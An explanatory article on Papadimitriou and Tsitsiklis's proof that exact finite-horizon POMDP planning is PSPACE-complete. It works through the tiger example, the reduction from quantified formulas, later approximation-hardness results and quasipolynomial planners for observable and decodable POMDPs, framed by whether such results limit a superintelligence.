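# Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's POMDP intractability result and limits on superintelligent optimization

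## Planning with a hidden state, and how its difficulty is measured

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it can only partly see. Operations researchers have studied such models since the 1960s, and AI researchers took them up later, because robots, doctors and Battleship players all must act on clues about a situation they cannot observe directly. In 1987 the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan in a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. If a widely held but unproved assumption is true, no fast method can solve every case of this problem.

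People have since used results of this kind in arguments about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some reason that if no machine can plan perfectly, there must be limits on what even a superintelligence could achieve. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether a nearly optimal plan is easier to find than the best one.

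### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the simpler case, in which the agent always sees the current state. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and two tables. One table gives T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The other gives R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. Some papers minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, which changes only the sign. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The horizon is the number of steps over which the rewards add up.

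A POMDP has the same ingredients plus a finite set of observations and a third table, O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observation o after action a leads to state s′. The agent receives the observation but never the state.

A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history of actions and observations. Exact planning means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward. The planner has all the tables from the start, so it doesn't need to learn how the world works, and the only difficulty is computational.

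### Two doors and a tiger

The standard toy example comes from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door. The problem has two states, three actions and two observations.

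At first the agent has no idea where the tiger is. Its belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed and done so far, is 0.5 for each side. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after each step:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" becomes 0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. A second growl from the right would instead return it to 0.5.

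If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100. On the last step, listening instead gives −1, so opening the door is better only when p is above 0.9. One growl is not enough, because it gives p = 0.85 and an expected reward of −6.5, but two growls that agree raise the expected reward to about +6.7.

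With a horizon of two steps, the agent does best by listening twice, for a total of -2. With three steps, it should listen twice, then open the other door if it heard the growl behind the same door both times, and listen again if it did not. The expected total is 2.72. An agent that could see the tiger would collect 30 over the same three steps.

Kaelbling and colleagues found that for long horizons, with later rewards slightly discounted, the best policy has a very short description. The agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer growls. If it hears correctly only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five growls.

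Listening does not change what is behind the doors. Its only value is the information it gives the agent for later decisions, and a good POMDP policy has to weigh that value against the immediate reward at every step.

### Why trying every policy fails

The obvious way to find the best policy is to list every policy and compare them. A policy for the tiger problem is a tree with one action at the root, one for each of the two possible observations, one for each of the four possible pairs of observations, and so on. At horizon 5, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points, with three possible actions at each.

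| Horizon | Decision points | Possible policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 15 | about 14 million |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 6 | 63 | about 10³⁰ |

A computer that checked a billion policies a second would need about a week for horizon 5 and about 36 trillion years for horizon 6.

An MDP also has a great many policies, but nobody has to list them. Dynamic programming starts from the last step, where the best action in each state is simply the one with the highest immediate reward, and works backwards:

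Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Vₜ₋₁(s′) ]

Here Vₜ(s) is the most the agent can expect from state s with t steps to go. If the tiger were visible, planning for horizon 5 would mean adding up 5 steps × 2 states × 3 actions × 2 possible next states = 60 terms. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) note in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that the work grows as K⁴ when the numbers of states and actions and the horizon are all at most K. The method works because the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so two histories that end in the same state need only one calculation.

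Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once an agent in a POMDP has the correct belief state, no further detail of its history would help it earn more reward. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and dynamic programming applies to it.

Planning over beliefs works very well for the tiger problem. The belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other since a door last opened, so at horizon 5 the agent can hold at most nine different beliefs when it chooses an action. The problem is therefore small enough to solve by hand, even though it has about 6 × 10¹⁴ policies.

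In other POMDPs, with A actions and Ω observations, there can be up to (AΩ)ᵗ histories after t steps, and each may lead to a different belief. Dobson and colleagues call this by its usual name, the "curse of history". Better algorithms discard any policy tree that some other tree matches or beats at every belief. This helps a lot in the tiger problem, where only 5 of the 27 two-step trees are ever worth using. But Kaelbling and colleagues reported that even their improved method became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

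The failure of brute force proves little about how hard a problem is, because a better method may exist, as it does for the tiger problem. Showing that a problem is hard requires an argument about all possible methods, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### How complexity theory measures difficulty

Complexity theorists usually begin by turning an optimization problem into a yes/no question. For planning, the question is whether some policy has an expected reward of at least v. In the tiger problem at horizon 3, the answer is yes for v = 2 and no for v = 3. Anyone who could compute the best value quickly could also answer this question quickly, so if the question is hard, computing the value is hard too. A full policy tree can be too long to write down, so asking only for a yes or no also ensures that any difficulty comes from finding the answer rather than writing it out.

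The difficulty of a problem is measured by how the running time grows with the size of the input, which here is the length of the tables that describe the problem. The usual measure is the worst case, the longest time a method takes on any input of a given size. A method counts as fast if that time is at most polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. At n = 100, the polynomial n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes/no questions that some method answers in polynomial time, including planning in an MDP.

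NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying all the groups.

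POMDP planning does not obviously fit this pattern. The natural proof of a "yes" answer is the policy, but with two possible observations at each step and a horizon of 100 steps, the policy tree has about 10³⁰ decision points, too many to check.

PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Because memory can be reused, a program with little memory can still run through an exponential number of possibilities, erasing each before it tries the next. Everything in NP is therefore also in PSPACE, because a program can check the possible short proofs one by one.

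Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast way to turn every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a fast method for Y would give a fast method for X. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it. NP-completeness is defined the same way for NP. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would therefore put all of PSPACE in P.

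The standard PSPACE-complete problem is quantified satisfiability. The input is a formula that combines true/false variables using "and", "or" and "not", preceded by a list that marks each variable "there exists" or "for all". This can be read as a game in which one player sets the "there exists" variables to try to make the formula true, and the other sets the "for all" variables to try to make it false. The players set the variables in the order listed.

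If a formula is true exactly when x and y are equal, the statement "for all y there exists x" is true, because the player choosing x sees y and copies it. "There exists x such that for all y" is false, because the opponent sees x and picks the opposite value for y. The formula is the same in both statements, and only what each player knows when choosing differs.

A program can decide who wins with very little memory because it needs to hold only the line of play it is examining, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ complete lines. A winning strategy for "there exists" is a tree with a reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent. A policy tree looks much the same, with observations in place of the opponent's moves. This resemblance alone does not make planning hard, because an MDP also alternates between the agent's choices and events outside its control, and it stays easy because many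 lines of play lead back to the same few states.

Completeness concerns the worst case, which limits what it implies about a particular problem. The tiger problem, for example, is an easy instance of a PSPACE-complete problem. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and that a proof of NP-completeness, once a reason to give up, is now a reason to try other approaches. Completeness also describes how difficulty grows as inputs get larger without limit, so it cannot show that any single problem of fixed size is infeasible to solve.

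### The assumption that P ≠ PSPACE

PSPACE-completeness rules out a worst-case polynomial-time method for exact planning in these POMDPs only if P and PSPACE are different, which nobody has proved. If they are equal, such a method exists, but nobody has found it.

Most theorists regard the assumption that P ≠ PSPACE as very safe. It is safer than the better-known assumption that P ≠ NP, because NP lies inside PSPACE. If P ≠ NP, then P ≠ PSPACE as well, but P could equal NP and still differ from PSPACE.

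Direct progress toward separating P from PSPACE has been slow. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation taking t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can run in only about √(t log t) memory. It follows that some problems solvable with memory proportional to n need nearly n² steps. Earlier bounds for general models of computation were only about n log n. This is still far short of separating P from PSPACE, which would require a problem of this kind that can't be solved within any fixed power of n steps.

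Williams notes that for decades the common belief seems to have been that no such saving of memory was possible, so the result is also a small warning about consensus. The result happened to favor P ≠ PSPACE, because it showed that memory is more powerful relative to time than people had thought.

AI systems settled many famous problems in 2026, so it matters when the status of these two questions was last checked. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolved 372 open problems, several of them central to theoretical computer science. The next morning, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP any closer to being solved.

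The nearest approach to a proof of P ≠ NP came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Theorists had thought of it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP.

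P versus NP was still open in early December. Fortnow said so on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December, adding that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. A reader replied that AI may soon get through centuries' worth of mathematics in months. After a year like this one, that is a fair objection to Fortnow's forecast, but not to his statement that the problem was open. A day later, the *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, discussed new work on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations but reported nothing on P versus NP. Nobody can have proved P = PSPACE by then either, since that would have settled P versus NP. A proof that P ≠ PSPACE would not necessarily have done so, but none appears to have followed Williams's result.

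## What Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis published *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 1987. They determined how hard exact planning is when the agent sees the whole state, only part of it, or none of it.

If the agent sees the state, the problem is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and at least as hard as every other problem in P. Fast methods exist, but using many processors instead of one probably would not make them dramatically faster. If actions also have certain outcomes, the work can be divided efficiently among processors.

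If the agent sees only part of the state, exact planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. This is Theorem 6, the result people usually cite. It holds even if the tables stay the same at every step and the horizon is shorter than the number of states. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, the problem stays PSPACE-hard even without sensor noise, when each state always produces the same observation. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a POMDP with random observations can be converted into one without them with only a polynomial increase in size.

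If the agent sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete (Corollary 2).

### Why polynomial memory is enough

A policy tree for a long horizon is too big to store, but a program can compute the value of the best policy without storing the tree. Let w(s) be the probability that the history so far occurs and leaves the world in state s. If the agent then takes action a and observes o, the new weights are

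w′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) w(s)

This is Bayes' rule from the tiger problem without the division. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis minimize costs, so let c(s, a) be the immediate cost of action a in state s. The lowest expected cost over the remaining h steps is then

Cₕ(w) = minₐ [ Σₛ w(s) c(s, a) + Σₒ Cₕ₋₁(w′) ]

with C₀ = 0. The program follows one history down to the horizon, adds up its costs, backs up a step, and reuses the memory for the next history. At any moment it holds one list of weights for each step of the current history. With two actions, two observations and a horizon of 100, it keeps about 100 lists while it works through some 10⁶⁰ histories.

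In the original proof, as *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) summarizes it, the program guesses the actions instead of trying them all. The proof then uses Savitch's theorem to remove the guesses, which at most roughly squares the program's memory. Both versions need a short horizon. A horizon of a billion steps takes ten digits to write down, but a history of that length would not fit in memory polynomial in the input.

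### Turning a formula into a planning problem

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is PSPACE-hard by reducing quantified satisfiability to it. Their construction turns any quantified formula into a POMDP whose lowest expected cost is 0 if the formula is true and more than 0 if it is false.

The formula is a list of m clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins a few variables, or their negations, with "or", so (x ∨ ¬y) means "x is true or y is false". The symbols ∃ and ∀ stand for "there exists" and "for all". The POMDP then runs as follows:

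1. A random draw picks one of the m clauses, each with probability 1/m. The agent does not see which.
2. The process goes through the n variables in order. The agent chooses true or false for each ∃ variable, and a fair coin decides each ∀ variable. The agent sees the result of every coin flip.
3. At the end, the agent pays a cost of 1 if the hidden clause is unsatisfied, and 0 otherwise.

The state needs to record only the hidden clause, the place in the list of variables, the value just set, and whether any value so far has satisfied the clause. It does not store the earlier values, which only the agent's own history contains. This keeps the POMDP small. Six states for each pair of a clause and a variable are enough, plus two final states per clause and a starting state. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a POMDP with about 240,000 states and a horizon of 2n + 2 = 202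 steps. (The journal printed 2m + 2, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis corrected in a one-line *Erratum*.)

The expected cost of a policy is the fraction of clauses it leaves unsatisfied, averaged over the coin flips. It is 0 only if the agent's choices satisfy every clause however the coins land, which means the ∃ player has a winning strategy. A fast method for exact planning would therefore quickly decide every quantified formula, and so every problem in PSPACE.

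Two small formulas show how this works. They have two-part clauses for brevity, though hard formulas need clauses with at least three parts.

In ∃x ∀y (x ∨ y)(x ∨ ¬y), the agent sets x to true. That satisfies both clauses whatever y is, so the cost is 0 and the formula is true.

In ∃x ∀y (x ∨ y)(¬x ∨ y), setting x to true satisfies the first clause, but the second then depends on the coin flip for y. The second clause is the hidden one half the time, and y comes up false half the time, so the expected cost is 1/4. Setting x to false swaps the roles of the two clauses, so the best possible expected cost is 1/4, and the formula is false.

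If the agent could see the clause in the second example, it would set x to true for (x ∨ y) and to false for (¬x ∨ y), avoiding any penalty even though the formula is false. Hiding the clause prevents this because the agent has to make one set of choices that works for all the clauses. If the clause were visible, the problem would be an MDP, and dynamic programming would solve it quickly.

The hidden clause also rules out the shortcut that makes MDPs easy, which is to treat all histories that end in the same state as one. The agent's belief depends on which clauses its history has satisfied so far, and different settings of the variables can satisfy different sets of clauses. After j variables, the agent may therefore have to distinguish as many as 2ʲ beliefs.

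If all the variables are ∃ variables, there are no coins and the agent has nothing to learn. The construction then encodes ordinary satisfiability, which is NP-complete, so planning without observations is NP-hard. The problem is also in NP, because a plan without observations is a list of actions whose expected cost a computer can check quickly. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) states that planning is also in NP for POMDPs with deterministic dynamics. So unless NP = PSPACE, PSPACE-hardness requires a hidden state, useful observations and chance events together.

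### A very small difference in cost

The proof depends on distinguishing a cost of 0 from a positive cost, which can be extremely close to 0. If a formula is false, every policy fails for at least one sequence of coin flips. With u ∀ variables, that sequence has probability 2⁻ᵘ, and it may leave only one of the m clauses unsatisfied. The proof therefore guarantees only that the expected cost is at least 2⁻ᵘ/m, which is never less than 2⁻ⁿ/m. In the second example, u = 1 and m = 2, which gives exactly 1/4.

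For larger formulas the guarantee becomes tiny, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ with 400 clauses and 50 ∀ variables. An agent that had run a policy with that expected cost once a second since the Big Bang would expect to have incurred a cost about once. Some false formulas do have a minimum expected cost this low, such as those the agent can satisfy unless every coin comes up true.

An exact planner has to distinguish such a formula from a true one, but a planner that may miss the best cost by 0.01 does not, because a policy with a cost of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ is within that error whether the formula is true or false. The construction rules out fast exact planning if P ≠ PSPACE, but it gives no reason to think that planning to within a fixed error such as 0.01 is hard.

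It is even easy to find approximately optimal policies for these particular POMDPs. If each clause contains three different variables, an agent that ignores the formula and flips a coin for every ∃ variable leaves the hidden clause unsatisfied only one time in eight, so its cost is always within 1/8 of the best possible.

The construction does rule out some demanding kinds of approximation. With no ∀ variables, a false formula has a cost of at least 1/m, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than that if P ≠ NP. Guaranteeing a cost of at most twice the minimum is also as hard as exact planning, because twice 0 is still 0. But this second result depends on how outcomes are scored. If the agent instead earned 1 for a satisfied clause and 0 for an unsatisfied one, the same two policies would earn 1 and almost exactly 1, so their ratio would be close to 1.

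A recent extension of the theorem depends even more visibly on rare events. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* also proves that planning stays PSPACE-hard if the agent sees the true state with probability 1/2. The proof uses the same kind of formula, and it works because an exact plan must still be right for the case where the agent never sees the state. If the agent has an independent 1/2 chance of seeing the state at each of the 2n + 2 steps, the probability of that case is about one in four trillion for a formula with 20 variables.

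### Planning in advance

Corollary 1 concerns an agent that tries to get around Theorem 6 by computing in advance, storing the results in a table, and looking them up when it acts. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, unless PSPACE = Σ₂ᵖ, no general method lets such an agent act optimally with a polynomial-size table and polynomial time per decision, however long the table took to prepare.

Σ₂ᵖ contains the questions of the form "is there a short string x such that, for every short string y, a fast check succeeds?" These questions have one "there exists" followed by one "for all", while quantified satisfiability allows the two to alternate any number of times. Most theorists think Σ₂ᵖ is smaller than PSPACE. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ PSPACE, because if P equalled PSPACE, Σ₂ᵖ would too.

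To prove the corollary, suppose a good table always existed. A quantified formula would then be true exactly when there is a table such that, for every sequence of coin flips, an agent using the table satisfies every clause. Given the table and the coin flips, a computer can quickly check whether the agent satisfies every clause by simulating it. Deciding whether a quantified formula is true would therefore be in Σ₂ᵖ, and so would all of PSPACE.

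The corollary allows the agent unlimited time to plan. The agent can then find an optimal policy, but it may not be able to compress that policy into a form it can store and use quickly. The tiger problem is different because its best long-run policy can be stated in one sentence about counting growls.

An answer can be hard to find even if it is short. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of the halting problem, whose answer is a single bit that no general method can compute. He proved a result like Corollary 1 for MDPs whose descriptions are much shorter than a list of their states. Some of these MDPs have no optimal policy of polynomial size, unless complexity classes that most theorists think are different turn out to be equal.

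Corollary 1 has the same limitation as Theorem 6. Its proof requires the table to work for every sequence of coin flips, so a table that fails on one sequence in a trillion does not count. The corollary leaves open whether a small table could be enough to act almost optimally.

### Related exact problems

Researchers have since worked out the complexity of many variants. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, found variants ranging from highly parallelizable to complete for exponential space. The table lists a few variants that matter for arguments about powerful planners. EXP and NEXP are like P and NP, but with exponential instead of polynomial time.

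| Exact planning problem | Complexity | Does its hardness depend on an unproved assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| POMDP with no observations | NP-complete | Yes |
| POMDP, best small policy | NP^PP-complete | Yes |
| POMDP, any policy | PSPACE-complete | Yes |
| Compactly described MDP, short horizon | PSPACE-complete | Yes |
| Compactly described MDP, general case | EXP-complete | No |
| MDP with listed states, very long horizon | EXP-complete | No |
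| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | No |

All the POMDPs in the table have short horizons and listed states, and so does the problem with several agents.

A policy too large to store is of little use, so it makes sense to look for the best small policy. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this problem in NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. NP^PP is like NP, except that checking a proposed answer can also be hard, because it may require counting the good outcomes among exponentially many. Limiting the size of the policy therefore probably makes planning easier but still leaves it hard.

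Compact descriptions matter because few real problems come with a list of states. Liberatore gives the example of ten coins with one action to toss each. One sentence describes the problem, but the full tables have 1,024 states and more than ten million probabilities. When difficulty is measured relative to the length of the compact description, planning is hard even if the agent sees everything. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that it is EXP-complete in general and PSPACE-complete for short horizons. Better sensors would therefore remove only the difficulty that comes from hidden state.

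A very long horizon has a similar effect. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) that finding the best first action in an ordinary MDP is EXP-complete if the input gives the horizon in binary, which allows the horizon to be exponential in the length of the input. This settled a question the 1987 paper had left open.

When several agents cooperate, each must act on its own observations without knowing what the others have seen. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that exact planning is NEXP-complete with only two agents, even if their observations together always reveal the state. In their construction, each agent receives a random location on a huge grid and must name the tile that belongs there. The agents can be sure to avoid a penalty only if they have agreed in advance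 on a tiling of the whole grid that follows certain rules, and deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

Theorists have proved that P differs from both EXP and NEXP, so no fast method can solve every case of the problems marked "No". For the 1987 theorem, the same conclusion still depends on the unproven assumption that P ≠ PSPACE. The recent proof that VP ≠ VNP does not change this because, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

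## Whether near-optimal plans are easier to find

The 1987 proof does not settle whether approximate planning is hard, because it depends on distinguishing a cost of 0 from one that may be as small as 2⁻ⁿ/m. Later proofs showed that nearly optimal plans are also hard to find in the worst case. But the proofs use POMDPs in which the agent learns almost nothing about the part of the state that matters, and approximation becomes much easier when observations are more informative.

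### Relative and additive error

A planner with relative error ε finds a policy that earns at least 1 − ε times the best possible expected reward. With additive error ε, the policy earns at least the best possible expected reward minus ε. If the best policy earns 50, the planner's policy must earn at least 45 with a relative error of 0.1, or at least 49.9 with an additive error of 0.1.

How strict an additive error is depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which plans are better, but it makes an error limit of 1 a thousand times stricter. Lusena and colleagues used this rescaling to show that, if rewards are non-negative and have no upper limit, a fast method with some fixed additive error exists exactly when fast methods exist for every relative error above 0.

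The scale also matters for one of their strongest-looking results. They proved that approximating the best policy for a compactly described MDP to within any fixed additive error is EXP-hard, so no fast method exists, and this does not depend on any unproved assumption. But their construction uses rewards too large to write out in full. A fixed error is negligible compared with those rewards, so the result shows little more than that exact planning is hard.

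### Turning a tiny gap into a large one

If the agent sees nothing, repetition is enough to make approximation hard. As in the 1987 construction, an agent facing a false formula with m clauses and only ∃ variables fails a test on a random clause with probability at least 1/m. Lusena and colleagues chained m² such tests together and gave a reward of 1 only for passing all of them. If the formula is true, the agent can earn 1 by repeating a satisfying assignment. If it is false, the agent's chance of success is at most

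(1 − 1/m)^(m²) ≤ e⁻ᵐ

With 20 clauses, this takes 400 tests, and the chance is about two in a billion. A fast planner that guaranteed even 1% of the best reward could therefore decide satisfiability, so no such planner exists unless P = NP.

Repetition alone does not work for formulas with ∀ variables, because widening a gap of 2⁻ⁿ/m would take exponentially many copies. Lusena and colleagues instead relied on Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an all-powerful but untrusted prover can convince a fast checker that the answer is "yes" by responding to random challenges. Shamir's proof translates a quantified formula into claims about polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a random point nearly always exposes a false claim.

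This yields a new formula with coin flips in place of the "for all" variables, and the answer no longer depends on a rare sequence of flips. The agent can satisfy the new formula with probability close to 1 if the original was true, but if the original was false, the probability is close to 0 whatever the agent does.

The POMDP then has to check the whole formula, because testing one random clause would shrink the gap again. It goes through the clauses, and the agent gives a value for each variable as it appears. The state is too small to store all the earlier values, so the agent could cheat by giving the same variable different values at different times. To prevent this, the process secretly stores the value of one random variable, and an agent that contradicts it earns nothing in any later round. With n variables, this check catches a cheating agent with probability at least 1/(2n) per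 round, so cheating adds at most about 2n to the total reward, however many rounds there are.

For example, with a formula of 100 variables, an error probability of 1/32 and 4,000 rounds, the best expected total is above 3,875 if the answer is "yes" and at most 325 if it is "no". Even a planner that guaranteed only a tenth of the best value could tell these cases apart. Lusena and colleagues concluded that no fast method can approximate the best value to within any constant factor unless P = PSPACE.

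Approximation with additive error is no easier. The reward in each round is at most 2, so dividing all rewards by 8,000 keeps the total between 0 and 1. The two values become about 0.48 and 0.04, and an estimate accurate to within 0.2 can still distinguish them. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) states the general result that approximating the best value to within a constant additive error is PSPACE-hard.

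They also answered the question that Corollary 1 left open, whether a small table is enough to act almost optimally. Some POMDPs have no such table, even of quasipolynomial size (about n raised to a power of log n), unless the exponential hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above EXP, collapses to its second level. If every POMDP had a short description of a nearly optimal policy, a computer could run that policy many times and average the rewards. The average would reveal a constant gap, though not one as small as 2⁻ⁿ/m, so short policies would serve as checkable proofs for every problem in PSPACE.

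Restricting the agent to policies that depend only on the current observation does not help either. Lusena and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a policy at least as good as the average policy of this kind.

### Planning with no last step

Exact planning over an infinite horizon is impossible in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that no program, however long it runs, can always decide whether a good enough policy exists. Their result covers total reward with or without discounting, average reward, and the goal of avoiding certain states. For the undiscounted criteria, it also covers approximation.

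Discounting makes approximation possible again. A discount factor β below 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by βᵗ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first N steps is worth at most

βᴺ + βᴺ⁺¹ + … = βᴺ / (1 − β)

With β = 0.95, the rewards after step N can add at most 20 × 0.95ᴺ to the total, which falls below 0.1 at N = 104. A planner can therefore find the best policy for 104 steps, act arbitrarily afterwards, and lose less than 0.1 out of a possible 20. With β = 0.99, keeping the loss below 0.1 takes 688 steps. The exact question stays undecidable because the best value may equal the threshold, and no finite series of approximations can confirm that the two are equal.

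If the discount and the error are fixed, the planner needs the same 104 steps however many states there are. Trying every history takes time proportional to about (AΩ)¹⁰⁴ for A actions and Ω observations. This is polynomial in A and Ω, but even two actions and two observations give 4 × 10⁶² histories. The hardness results above require a horizon that grows with the problem, or rewards that grow to make up for the discount. Lusena and colleagues used growing rewards to extend their result on planning without observations to the discounted case.

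### Few reachable beliefs

The hardness results concern only the worst case, so theorists have looked for properties that make good approximation possible.

One such property is a small set of reachable beliefs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the probabilities in two beliefs differ by a total of δ, the best expected rewards from those beliefs over H steps differ by at most Hδ. A planner can therefore use a limited set of representative beliefs if every belief the agent can reach is close to one of them. According to Dobson and colleagues, Hsu, Lee and Rong showed in 2007 that approximate planning is efficient when a small set of representative beliefs is enough. The tiger problem is an extreme case, with nine reachable beliefs at horizon 5.

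The representative set can be large even when the sensor is good. Golowich and colleagues describe a POMDP with m states in which the agent sees the true state half the time and nothing otherwise. Each action moves the world from one chosen state to another. If the agent sees nothing for long enough, it can shape its belief into almost any distribution, so the representative set has to be exponentially large. But the agent sees nothing for 50 steps in a row only about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so an approximate planner can ignore that case.

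### Observations that reveal the state

Moitra, in *Reinforcement Learning without Intractable Oracles?*, points out that observations in the hard instances say nothing about the state. In the 1987 construction, for example, they reveal nothing about the hidden clause. Golowich and colleagues asked what happens if the observations are at least somewhat informative. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

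Σₒ |Pr(o | b) − Pr(o | b′)| ≥ γ · Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|

In words, if two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least γ times that amount. A sensor that shows the true state with probability γ, and nothing otherwise, meets this condition. The condition does not restrict how actions change the world.

An agent in such a POMDP can forget its distant past. If it starts from a uniform belief and uses only the last L actions and observations, its expected error shrinks exponentially as L grows. The planner can then apply dynamic programming to short windows of history. For S states, it finds a policy within ε of the best in time

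H · (AΩ)^(C log(SH/ε) / γ⁴)

where C is a constant. For fixed γ and ε, this is quasipolynomial.

The theorem describes how running time grows, but it does not provide a usable planner. With ten states and γ = 1/2, the better of the paper's two bounds requires a window of about two million steps to reduce the expected error in the belief to a few hundredths.

Finding near-optimal plans can remain hard even when observations distinguish every pair of states. Golowich and colleagues showed this by splitting each hidden clause into two states with very different observations. The observations look the same for every clause when averaged over a clause's two states, so the agent still cannot tell which clause it faces.

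### Decodable POMDPs

In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues found a weaker condition that also allows quasipolynomial-time planning. A decoder is a rule that guesses the current state from the current observation alone. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least ρ whatever the state is:

Σₒ Pr(o | s) · D(s | o) ≥ ρ for every state s

Here D(s | o) is the probability that the decoder guesses s after observation o. Guessing at random achieves ρ = 1/S, so the condition is useful only if ρ stays well above zero as problems grow. In the 1987 construction it does not, because no decoder can identify a hidden clause among m with probability above 1/m in every case.

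Suppose a building's rooms come in pairs, and a robot's sensor cannot tell the two rooms in a pair apart. This POMDP is not γ-observable for any γ above 0, because some different beliefs give the same probabilities for observations. But a decoder that picks one of the two rooms at random is right half the time, so ρ = 1/2. Dobson and colleagues proved that every γ-observable POMDP is at least γ²/9-decodable. A computer can find the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

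Their planner finds a policy within ε of the best in time at most

poly(input size) · (C₁AΩSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε) / ρ)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. The exponent comes from the length of history the planner has to keep. The chance that the decoder is wrong L times in a row is at most

(1 − ρ)ᴸ ≤ e^(−ρL)

This is at most δ once L reaches log(1/δ)/ρ, using natural logarithms. With ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.001, 14 steps are enough.

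If the agent knew that a guess was right, it could forget everything before that moment. It doesn't know which guesses are right, so the planner keeps three things:

1. the actions, observations and guesses from the last L steps;
2. the current time;
3. a probability for each possible time of the most recent correct guess.

For each of those times, Bayes' rule gives a belief about the current state from the stored steps alone. The agent's belief is a weighted average of these, and older history can affect it only through the weights. The planner rounds the weights to a grid and applies dynamic programming to the resulting finite set of cases.

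The full proof uses a window of (2/ρ) log(4H²/ε) steps, partly because the errors must stay small over the whole horizon. With ρ = 1/2, a horizon of 100 and an error of 1 out of a possible 99, the window is 43 steps long. For two actions, ten observations and ten states, the number of different windows is bounded by about 10⁹⁹. That is fewer than the roughly 10¹²⁹ full histories, but still too many to list.

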